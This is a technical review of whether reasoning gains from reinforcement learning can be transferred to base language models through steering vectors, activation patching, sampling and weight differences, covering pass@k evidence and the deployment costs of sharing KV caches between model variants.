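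This time, a slightly larger patch did not work. At layer 5, copying the 16 directions of greatest difference from the geometry LoRA raised the error to 16.1 characters, and copying 64 had almost no effect. Recovering 68% of the improvement took 1,024 directions. Between layers 14 and 20, though, 64 directions recovered about as much. The layers in between seem to concentrate a widely spread change into a few directions, so whether a small patch is enough can depend on the layer.

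### When reinforcement learning reorganizes one layer and the decision happens in another

The most visible change from reinforcement learning can be the wrong one to copy. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train small language models to play tic-tac-toe. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the largest changes were around layer 12. When they mapped the activations for different boards, the separation between early, middle and late stages of the game became 8.5 times as strong during training, while the separation by whose turn it was fell to about one-seventeenth of its original strength.

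These changes affected the prominence of information the base model already had. Simple classifiers could decode both properties perfectly from the activations of both the base and RL-tuned models. Steering along the turn direction in the middle layers did not change the chosen move, although equally strong steering along random directions disrupted it.

The researchers then patched activations between pairs of boards that had different best moves. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Nagar and Tan conclude that the move depends on the late-layer state and not on the reorganized middle layers.

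The failed patches are weaker evidence than the steering result. They changed only the position where the model was about to answer, so later layers could still read the original board from the other tokens. Both runs also used the same model, so the experiment does not test what the base model could do with the RL-tuned model's activations. The experiment does show that researchers should not choose what to copy just by the largest change.

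### A direction that works only in the reasoning model

In the months experiment, the base model could use the right activations once researchers had found them. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* describes a direction that the base model already has but does not use in the same way as the finetuned model. The study compares Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so it concerns distillation, not reinforcement learning.

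The researchers collected the distilled model's answers to 300 prompts and had GPT-4o mark the sentences where the model backtracked, that is, abandoned or questioned its line of reasoning. They ran both models on this text and recorded the activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence. For each model, they averaged these activations and subtracted the average over all the sentences to get a mean-difference vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

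Each vector made the distilled model backtrack more. Without steering, about 0.7% of its words were "wait" or "hmm". With its own vector, that share rose to 14.8% at a strength of 8 and 52.4% at a strength of 12. The base model's vector had a similar effect. These figures show control over a behavior rather than a recovered gain, because the study did not measure accuracy and text that is half "wait" and "hmm" is not good reasoning.

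In the base model, neither vector produced a single "wait" or "hmm" at any strength.

The vector from the base model does not directly promote the word "wait", so the distilled model's later layers must turn it into backtracking. The researchers suggest that the vector corresponds to a concept already represented in the base model, and that fine-tuning connected this concept to backtracking. They looked for signs that the concept was uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

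The design rules out two of the explanations fairly well. The same vector worked in the distilled model, so the researchers had not copied a useless direction. They also steered both models throughout their answers, so a difference in persistence is unlikely. That leaves the later layers as the most likely obstacle.

The direction may also work only alongside other signals that the distilled model supplies. The researchers think it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, because it was active in much of the distilled model's ordinary text, sometimes without any backtracking, and some backtracking occurred without it. The direction is sufficient for backtracking in that model but may not be necessary, since they did not test whether removing it stops the backtracking.

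The measure may also exaggerate the contrast because it counts only two words. A base model that seldom writes "wait" could reconsider a step by writing "this is wrong" or "let us check". But another experiment on the same two models supports the same conclusion. The hybrid in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* used vectors fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, and it recovered none of the distilled model's gain. The same method worked much better for models trained by reinforcement learning, so this obstacle may be much smaller for RL gains.

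### Telling the explanations apart

If researchers copy a small subspace at a few tokens and the base model does not improve, three changes to the experiment would help show why. For each possible explanation, the table gives the result to expect if nothing else is preventing the improvement.

| Explanation | Copy the whole state at those tokens | Use the trained model's later layers | Copy the subspace at every token |
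|---|---|---|---|
| The patch copied the wrong part | Gain appears | Little change | Little change |
| Later layers do not respond | Little change | Gain appears | Little change |
| The state has to last | Little change | Little change | Gain appears |

Copying the whole state shows whether the missing information was at that layer. If the copy works, researchers can gradually shrink the patch to find the part that matters, as Todd and colleagues did with the directions of greatest difference. The test has to use a middle layer to avoid copying the answer.

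Changing the later layers means building a model from two sets of weights. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) shows that such combinations can work. It exchanged blocks of layers between two 64-layer models trained with reinforcement learning to write code. One model ran into time limits more often than the other. Exchanging layers 24 to 31 moved about half of that difference, and layers 16 to 47 moved all of it or slightly more.

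The trained later layers might produce the gain without the patch, so this test needs four models: the base model alone, with the patch, with the trained later layers, and with both. If the patch alone added 1 point, the later layers alone added 4 and the two together added 30, most of the gain would depend on the combination. For the backtracking direction, researchers could keep Llama-3.1-8B's first ten layers, take the rest from the distilled model and add the vector at layer 10. If this combined model backtracked much more with the vector than without it, the trained later layers would be what the base model lacked. If it did not, the direction probably also depends on signals from the distilled model's early layers.

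Moving trained layers doesn't show that training had to change them. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested which layers need to change by freezing groups of them during reinforcement learning on models that accept images. Freezing the late layers substantially reduced performance, while freezing the early layers gave better results than ordinary reinforcement learning. The late layers therefore had to change for these models to get the full gain.

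To test persistence, researchers could copy the trained model's activations for the first 50 tokens of an answer, then the first 500, then the whole answer. They should also compare copying the actual values with holding them at a constant level, since the clamp on R may have failed because the values have to change rather than because they have to last.

The text complicates this test, because each token a patched model writes affects everything after it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced about 4% of a base model's tokens with the RL-tuned model's choices, its average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RL-tuned model's 6,504. They copied no activations, so changing the text was enough to lengthen the answers. But they replaced tokens throughout each answer, so the result does not show that a brief intervention would be enough. To separate the effect of the text from that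 of the activations, researchers could stop patching partway through an answer, then compare the model's continuation with that of an unpatched base model given the same text. If both were equally accurate, the gain would come from the text. If the previously patched model did better, some of the gain would be in the activations stored in its KV cache.

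## Whether a portable gain was already in the base model

When a fixed vector reproduces an RL gain in the base model, it is tempting to conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model nothing new. The argument usually runs as follows:

1. A constant vector adds no new computation that depends on the input, because the base model's own weights still process every prompt.
2. Adding a constant vector to the base model recovers the gain.
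3. The base model could therefore already do the task, and reinforcement learning only elicited the ability.

### What a constant can do inside a network

The vector is the same for every input, but the steered network can still compute something that the base model never does. Suppose one unit of the base model receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose a unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is 0 or 1. Its output is positive only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Adding a constant of 1 inside the brackets gives max(0, x₁ + x₂), which is positive when at least one input is 1, so the unit now computes "or". The weights already added the two inputs, and the constant only moved the threshold, so people could disagree about whether the constant elicited the "or" computation or created it.

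Constants can do more in a large network. A large negative constant switches a unit off for every input, so a set of constants can select which units the network uses. In a wide enough network with random weights, the right selection could produce a useful function that nobody would say the network already had.

In practice, fitted vectors probably do less than this. Meral and colleagues needed few training prompts to fit vectors for text rendering, so those vectors probably mostly direct computations the image model already had. But fitted vectors can also add something new. In the DreamBooth control, which used supervised fine-tuning, they recovered most of the gain in likeness to fictional people the base model could not have known.

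### What the recovered score measures

A vector can recover a gain in score without recovering better answers, because the gain may come from a change in how the model formats its answers. Researchers grade a model's output with an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in the text. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored the same outputs with different extractors. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-7B's score by 30.6 percentage points when the extractor read only boxed answers. The improvement was 9.8 points when the extractor also accepted sentences such as "The correct answer is B".

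Across three multiple-choice tests and four pairs of 7B models, answer format accounted for 82% of the reported gain, and for 77% when AI models, rather than Lyu's extractor, read the answers. A vector that only made the base model box its answers could therefore recover most of these gains. The base model could already do the task, but only because reinforcement learning had mostly improved where the model wrote its answer.

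The problem doesn't affect every test. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and RL-tuned models boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's extractor could read, so scoring only boxed answers produced almost no gain from format. The same was true for a 32B pair, trained with a different recipe, on multiple-choice tests.

The prompt can also make the base model look worse than it is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B do much worse with the official chat template. If researchers measure the base model with that template, a vector could recover part of the apparent gain just by undoing the harm the template caused.

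### What "could already do" means

Even when the answers really improve, saying the base model "could already do the task" can mean that it succeeds with some prompt, within some number of attempts, or after some intervention on its activations.

A prompt is the easiest of these for a user to supply. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes one that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. But a prompt won't necessarily work where another intervention does. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on AIME problems, forcing an opening word recovered far less of the gain than copying a few of the RL-tuned model's tokens. Imitating that model's habits with a fixed rule, by forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain points, cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

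An ability can also be "already there" in the sense that the model succeeds within many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts can produce a correct solution, but a user without an answer key may have no way to tell which one it is. This sense needs a limit on attempts, because random typing would eventually solve any problem. Interventions need a limit too, because an unrestricted one could supply the answer. Anyone who claims that an ability was "already there" needs to state which sense they mean and how much help they allow.

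### Pass@k

The standard measure of success within many attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem, researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 20%, and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

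RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the RL-tuned model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But pass@100, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts, falls from 99.4% to 50%, because the RL-tuned model never solves the second problem.

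Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-tuned models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. (For programming and images, the base models had already been through instruction tuning.) In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

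| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its SimpleRL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes the model find its existing solutions more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

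They also argue that the RL-tuned model's solutions were already likely under the base model. They measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability, on average, to the tokens in a text. For two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on the RL-tuned model's answers was similar to the lower perplexities among its own answers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, even apart from the small number of problems. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can stay low even if the base model is unlikely to produce a few decisive ones. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and at five of them the base model gives the chosen token a probability of 1% instead of 50%. Perplexity rises by only 2%, but the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of about 300 million. Reinforcement learning changes the model's preferences at a similarly small share of positions,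 so low perplexity does not show that the base model would often write these solutions.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

A correct answer can also come from a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random like this, but the chance of a correct guess means that a high pass@1024 isn't always evidence of reasoning.

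Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems that it answered correctly. On the AIME, it did so for 5 of the 6 clear cases. The numbers for the RL-tuned model were similar.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which has the same formula but counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. If only one of the two correct answers in the earlier example had sound reasoning, the score for three attempts would fall from 53% to 30%.

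The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO version and used another AI model to check the reasoning several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RL-tuned model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result matters more because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and the AMC23 competition test, and the RL-tuned model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

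These results do not directly contradict the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, which covered few problems and a smaller model. The results also depend on the AI judge, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from a version of R1. The judge might therefore favor solutions in a similar style, though the team checked some of its judgments by hand.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of sampled solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. With many samples, the average GRPO advantages are

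sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the advantages are about +1.46 and −0.36, so training favors sound reasoning. But this requires the model to produce some sound solutions already. If p is 0, training has none to reinforce. The theory is therefore compatible with the view that reinforcement learning mainly elicits abilities, even though the team presents its results as evidence against that view.

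### New problems solved and old ones lost

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies that the starting model does not reach even with extensive sampling. However, Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* also found some loss in pass@k.

Gains and losses can occur together, and a single pass@k score combines them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends measuring separately whether training preserves rare correct solutions, makes reliable ones more frequent, or discovers new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these during training, but lost the ability to solve other problems that it could solve before. So pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve new problems.

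Some of the new successes may be luck. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256. Sampling the base model again would show how many problems become "solvable" with no training. The study also found that training only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests, which is harder to explain as luck.

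*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features in the activations that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a significant one by the end. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning built the corresponding behaviors from scratch, but the links may have existed early on and been too weak to detect.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found little change of this kind. They studied 13 checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had already had other post-training. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also inserted arithmetic mistakes into solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's activations. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint,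 so reinforcement learning had not made the mistakes easier to detect.

The pair conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only how the model used it. Their evidence is limited because the gain was small and they did not test the base model itself, since their first checkpoint came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Pass@256 also rose by 3 problems out of 128, and if the rise is real, it is slight evidence that training added new ability.

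Zhang and colleagues found that, with 256 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 61.6% of AIME problems and its RL-tuned version solved 61.4%, but the hybrid, in which the base model copies some of the RL-tuned model's tokens, solved 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the RL-tuned model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not quite. The RL-tuned model's choices may therefore help the base model solve problems that neither model solves reliably alone. Pass@k measures which problems a model can solve by its own sampling, so it can miss the value of the choices the model learned from reinforcement learning.

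### Training on random rewards

Some of the strongest evidence for elicitation comes from training with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model mathematics. The training must have increased the frequency of useful behavior already present in the model. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule, which can favor whatever the model was already likely to write.

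But the effect depends on the model and the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another is that random rewards help any sufficiently strong model. The review leaves open which explanation is right.

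If the model had memorized solutions, those solutions were already in the base model, but memorizing them is different from being able to solve new problems. Several of the steering vector experiments used this same model and test, so the large shares of the gain they recovered are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure what further training can bring out of a model without feedback on correctness. One experiment trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a math problem changed the result sharply, apparently because the instruction prompted relevant behavior that random updates could then sometimes reinforce. Uninformative training may therefore bring out an ability that a model does not show when simply asked.

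### Better sampling from an unchanged model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved a base model's answers without changing its weights or intervening on its activations. They changed only how the software selects text. If the model gives a whole answer x the probability p(x), their method aims to sample it with a probability proportional to

p(x)^α

with α = 4. This makes likely answers much more likely relative to the others.

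The result differs from that of lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time. Suppose there are two possible first steps: A, which leads to one answer with probability 40%, and B, which leads to two answers with probability 30% each. If only the first step is sharpened, with an exponent of 4, the weights are 0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B, and the model samples A 16% of the time. If whole answers are sharpened, the weights are 0.4⁴ for A and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ for B, and the model samples A 61% of the time. Sharpening whole answers therefore favors steps that lead to a single very likely answer.

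Computing p(x)^α for every possible answer is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of text, then the software repeatedly picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything after it. The software keeps or rejects each rewrite based on how probable the old and new versions are, then moves on to the next block. This method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

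On MATH-500, the new method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8% with no training. GRPO raised it to 78.5%, so the method recovered 87% of the RL gain. However, lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0%, and the new method recovered 61% of the remaining difference between that score and GRPO's.

The method did much worse in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. On MATH-500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain over low-temperature sampling on three other models. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% with the method and 10.0% without it, while the RL-tuned model scored 23.1%. The method failed partly because the sampler left more of the long answers unfinished. Better sampling may therefore account for much of the gain on easier problems, but these tests give no evidence that it accounts for the gain on hard ones.

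### Equal scores and different mechanisms

A steered base model and an RL-tuned model may use different computations even if they score equally well. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether effective steering recreates a model's natural activations. The experiment compared two prompts in the same model and involved no reinforcement learning.

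The researchers gave the model prompts with ten correct examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and prompts with the same words but shuffled translations. They averaged the outputs of selected attention heads over the correct prompts to make a steering vector. Adding this vector while the model processed a shuffled prompt made the model favor the right answer again.

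If the vector works by recreating the state that correct examples produce, then copying that state directly and adding a vector scaled to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' states should both work too. The table gives the increase in the model's preference for the right answer, as a share of the increase from copying the natural state at the chosen layer and every later one.

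| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural state | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the vector at full size | 54.4% | 82.4% |

The full-size vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They changed the answer by pushing the model into a state far from its normal one. In Qwen, vectors for other purposes worked just as well at the same length, so the effect was not specific to the task.

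The team contrasts this with an edit that does change what the model computes from. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach a Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then changed the internal representation of the latest state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after control edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only promoted one answer.

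These experiments test steering vectors on one task and at one layer per model, and the researchers chose settings where steering worked well. They still show that a vector's success does not establish how the unsteered model does the task. Similarly, a vector that works in the base model doesn't test the claim that RL "only elicited" an ability, because that claim is about the RL-tuned model. The evidence from image models is better than a score alone, because the RL-tuned text-rendering model kept nearly all of its gain when it read keys and values from the steered base model. For language models, Sinii and colleagues found that vectors and full training sometimes generalized differently, so equal scores may come from different solutions.

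### What a failed transplant shows

If no vector or patch recovers a gain, that also doesn't show that the base model lacks the ability, because researchers may have extracted the wrong activations or inserted them in the wrong place.

In an experiment by Shih and colleagues, a model given correct examples in the prompt chose the right answer in all 64 test cases, so its weights could do the task. Yet copying the exact state from one layer of that run into another run had almost no effect. If the two runs had come from a base model and an RL-tuned model, the failure could easily have looked like evidence of a new ability.

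Extraction methods also differ greatly in how much of a gain they recover. Meral and colleagues recovered nearly all of the text-rendering gain with fitted vectors, but if they had tried only averaged vectors, they might have concluded that most of it was new. Similarly, Du and colleagues recovered little of the gain by holding arithmetic features at a constant level, although a related base model could solve all 29 of the problems they sampled repeatedly.

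Vectors switched on at chosen moments recovered far less of the gain from distillation than from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found a matching difference with pass@k, where a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Together, these results make it more likely that distillation added something new, though the vector result alone would not show this.

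Researchers could test both inferences on skills whose origin they know. They could invent an arithmetic operation, confirm that the base model almost never applies it correctly in thousands of attempts, and use reinforcement learning to teach it in stages, starting with cases the model sometimes gets right by chance. They could then fit vectors to this model and to a second model trained on a skill the base model already had. If the vectors recovered both gains equally well, researchers could not use a high recovered share to tell whether a skill was new.

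## What the results mean for deployment

The simplest way to deploy gains from reinforcement learning is to replace the base model with the trained one, but this takes a lot of storage when developers train separate versions for many skills. Each fully trained version of Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. If the gains can be moved to the base model as activations, one copy of that model can provide all of them.

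### From test result to decision

The table shows what each test result implies for Llama-3.1-8B. Its resource estimates assume 16-bit numbers, one vector per layer and a rank-64 LoRA on every attention and MLP matrix.

| Test result | Extra storage per skill | Extra arithmetic per token | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed vector recovers the gain | 0.26 MB | Under 0.001% | Keep the base model and add the vectors |
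| Vectors need timing, and the base model's activations can supply it | About 4 MB | Well under 1% | Build a gate |
| Vectors need timing that only the trained model can supply | 16 GB | About 100% | Run the trained model alone |
| Only per-input patching recovers the gain | 16 GB | About 100% | Run the trained model alone |
| Nothing transfers | 336 MB for a LoRA, 16 GB for all weights | About 2% for a separate LoRA, none for all weights | Ship the LoRA or the trained weights |

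Wherever the trained model would have to keep running, using it alone gives the full gain for half the arithmetic.

The 4 MB for a gate is roughly the combined size of the vectors and the network that sets their strength in the hybrid based on Qwen2.5-7B. That hybrid still needed the trained model to choose the category of each step, so the second row describes a system that the hybrid's designers did not build.

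Vectors are much smaller than adapters, but the difference matters only to a deployer with a great many skills. A thousand sets of vectors would need 262 MB, while a thousand rank-64 LoRAs would need 336 GB. But a rank-1 LoRA needs only about 5 MB, and its shift can vary with the input. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* that serving software can process requests for different LoRAs in one batch. For a deployer with ten skills, saving storage is a weak reason to accept the lower scores of vectors, which were 5 to 7 points below full training on some mathematics models.

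### Sharing a KV cache between variants

The table does not account for the KV cache. A vector added at an early layer changes the keys and values in every later layer, so each skill produces a different cache for the same document. LoRAs and full weight changes have the same effect. Only a vector added after the last layer leaves the cache unchanged.

These caches can be large. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) reports a 940 MB cache for a prompt of 8,192 tokens in Qwen3-1.7B, whose weights take up 3.5 GB. Computing the cache took nearly half a second. If ten variants process the same document, the operator has to compute and store ten caches, unless the variants can share one.

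Several teams have tested this kind of sharing. Their experiments cover fine-tuned variants in general and do not isolate the effects of reinforcement learning.

*DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied eight pairs of models, each with a common ancestor and the same architecture. When one model read the other's entire cache, most pairs lost more than half their accuracy on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. But the damage came mainly from a few layers, about 11% on average, and these were largely the same for different inputs. The system finds these sensitive layers in advance, recomputes them with the receiving model and reuses the rest. With almost no loss of quality, the first token arrived about 3.1 times sooner, and the system handled up to four times as many requests. According to *LRAgent* (2026), the recommended setting for DroidSpeak is to recompute a third of the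 layers.

Rajput reused the entire cache and lost much less accuracy. The base model processed all of the prompt except its last token, and a rank-16 LoRA then wrote the answer. On 500 GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 49.8%. With a second LoRA trained from a different random seed, it fell by 0.8 points. The LoRAs changed only the attention matrices, which may have kept their caches closer to the base model's.

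The base model alone scored 8.4%, so the first LoRA kept 90% of its lead while using a cache it had not generated. This fits the finding by Loos and Eberle that capabilities depend mostly on the weights that generate the answer. However, the lead partly reflects the limit of 160 tokens per answer, which the base model reached on every problem.

Sharing a cache saves time only on reading the prompt. In Rajput's tests, it cut the wait for the first token from 486 to 30 milliseconds with 8,192-token prompts. On GSM8K, where the prompts were short, complete answers took 3.1 seconds with sharing and 2.8 without, because the model wrote more when the cache was shared. Reinforcement learning often makes answers much longer, so an RL-tuned model would gain little from a shared cache on short mathematics problems but could gain a lot when answering questions about long documents.

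Developers can also design an adapter so that sharing is exact. Activated LoRA switches the adapter on only after a particular sequence of tokens. For an input z to an attention layer, the key is

before activation: W_K z

after activation: (W_K + ΔW_K) z

The queries and values follow the same rule. Every token before the activation point therefore has the same cache that the base model would have produced, and any number of activated LoRAs can use it. When the base model resumes, it has to recompute only the tokens after that point.

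In tests by Li and colleagues, activated LoRA cut the time to the first token by a factor of more than 100 in the best case, and the time to produce 16 tokens by a factor of up to 58, compared with ordinary LoRA. Because the adapter can't change how the model processes earlier text, it needs a higher rank than an ordinary LoRA, and accuracy drops slightly on more complex tasks. *ICaRus* goes further by freezing everything that writes the cache and training only the part that reads it, so all variants have identical caches throughout.

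An operator could also add a steering vector only from the start of the answer, which would let all skills share the prompt's cache. It is unclear whether this would preserve the gain, because the vectors that matched full reinforcement learning acted on the prompt as well.

### Safety behavior in mixed caches

Sharing a cache can change a model's behavior as well as its accuracy. In Loos and Eberle's cache-patching experiments, fine-tuned models that read the base model's cache mostly lost their conventions and dispositions. Some of those dispositions were harmful, so they suggest that serving a fine-tuned model over a base model's cache could reduce unintended misbehavior. But they also cite an October 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, *To Cache or Not to Cache*, as evidence that the same practice can remove safety behavior that developers intended.

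Safety behavior can also pass from one model to another. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Rasymas, 2026) converted one model's caches into a form that another could read. With two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, the receiving model did as well as if it had read the conversation itself, except that it inherited refusals from the source model in 6% of cases.

Evaluating each model's safety separately would miss these effects, because behavior depends on the combination of cache and weights. Operators who share caches therefore need to test the combinations they serve.

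They also need to know when they are sharing caches. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) examined three programs that connect vLLM, a widely used serving system, to a shared store of caches. All three looked up caches by the prompt's tokens alone, so two requests with the same prompt could receive the same cache even if they were meant for different adapters or weight versions. Including the adapter and weight version in the lookup key would prevent this.

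### Moving vectors to a related model

Developers often update their models and would prefer not to repeat reinforcement learning each time. They can move a steering vector to another model only if both models have residual streams of the same width, and moving a full set of vectors also requires the same number of layers. Even then, the vectors may not help.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested this with vectors trained by reinforcement learning in one model and added to a related model. The table shows the second model's gain as a percentage of its gain from vectors trained for it.

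| Family | Vectors from | Gain in base version | Gain in Instruct version | Gain in Math version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base | 100% | 94% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruct | 38% | 100% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Math | 32% | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 100% | 55% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct | 36% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 74% | −34% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 100% | 74% | No such version |
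| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 28% | 100% | No such version |

Across the 14 transfers between different models, vectors kept an average of 37% of the gain. Those trained in a base version kept 55% to 94% in the Instruct version, while those trained in the Instruct version kept only 28% to 38% in the base version. One possible reason is that vectors trained in a base model add general habits, such as working step by step, that also help the Instruct model. An Instruct model may already have those habits, so its vectors could depend on features that instruction tuning added.

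A deployer who updates a model should therefore expect to train or fit new vectors. The old vectors may be a useful starting point, but they can also do harm, as the Math vectors did in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Adding a weight difference

A gain that needs the trained weights isn't tied to one model either. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, moved one by subtracting the weights of one model from those of another and adding the result to a third:

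v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

θ_new = θ_target + αv

Each θ stands for all the weights of a model. The first two models are versions of Qwen2.5 trained on GSM8K, one with GRPO and one with supervised fine-tuning, and the target is the official Instruct model of the same size. The "vector" v has one number for each of the model's weights, so it is a weight change, not a steering vector in the sense used here. α sets the strength of the change, and 1 worked best of the four values the team tried on the smaller model.

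| Model and test | Target | Target + v | Target + v, with prompt | GRPO model, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% | 57.3% |
| 1.5B, BigBenchHard | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| 7B, BigBenchHard | 27.3% | 28.2% | 28.7% | 28.2% |

BigBenchHard is a set of difficult logic and language problems, and "with prompt" means that the prompt also included an instruction to think step by step. The paper's abstract reports a 4.9-point improvement on GSM8K, which combines the effects of v and the instruction. The team did not test the instruction on the unmodified target, so only the 2.6-point improvement measured without it clearly comes from v.

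Even those points are uncertain, because they come from a single run and amount to about 34 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The target's scores are also suspiciously low. The 7B model's 55.3% on GSM8K is more than 20 points below both baselines that Morris and colleagues used for the same model, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting or from answers that suit the grader.

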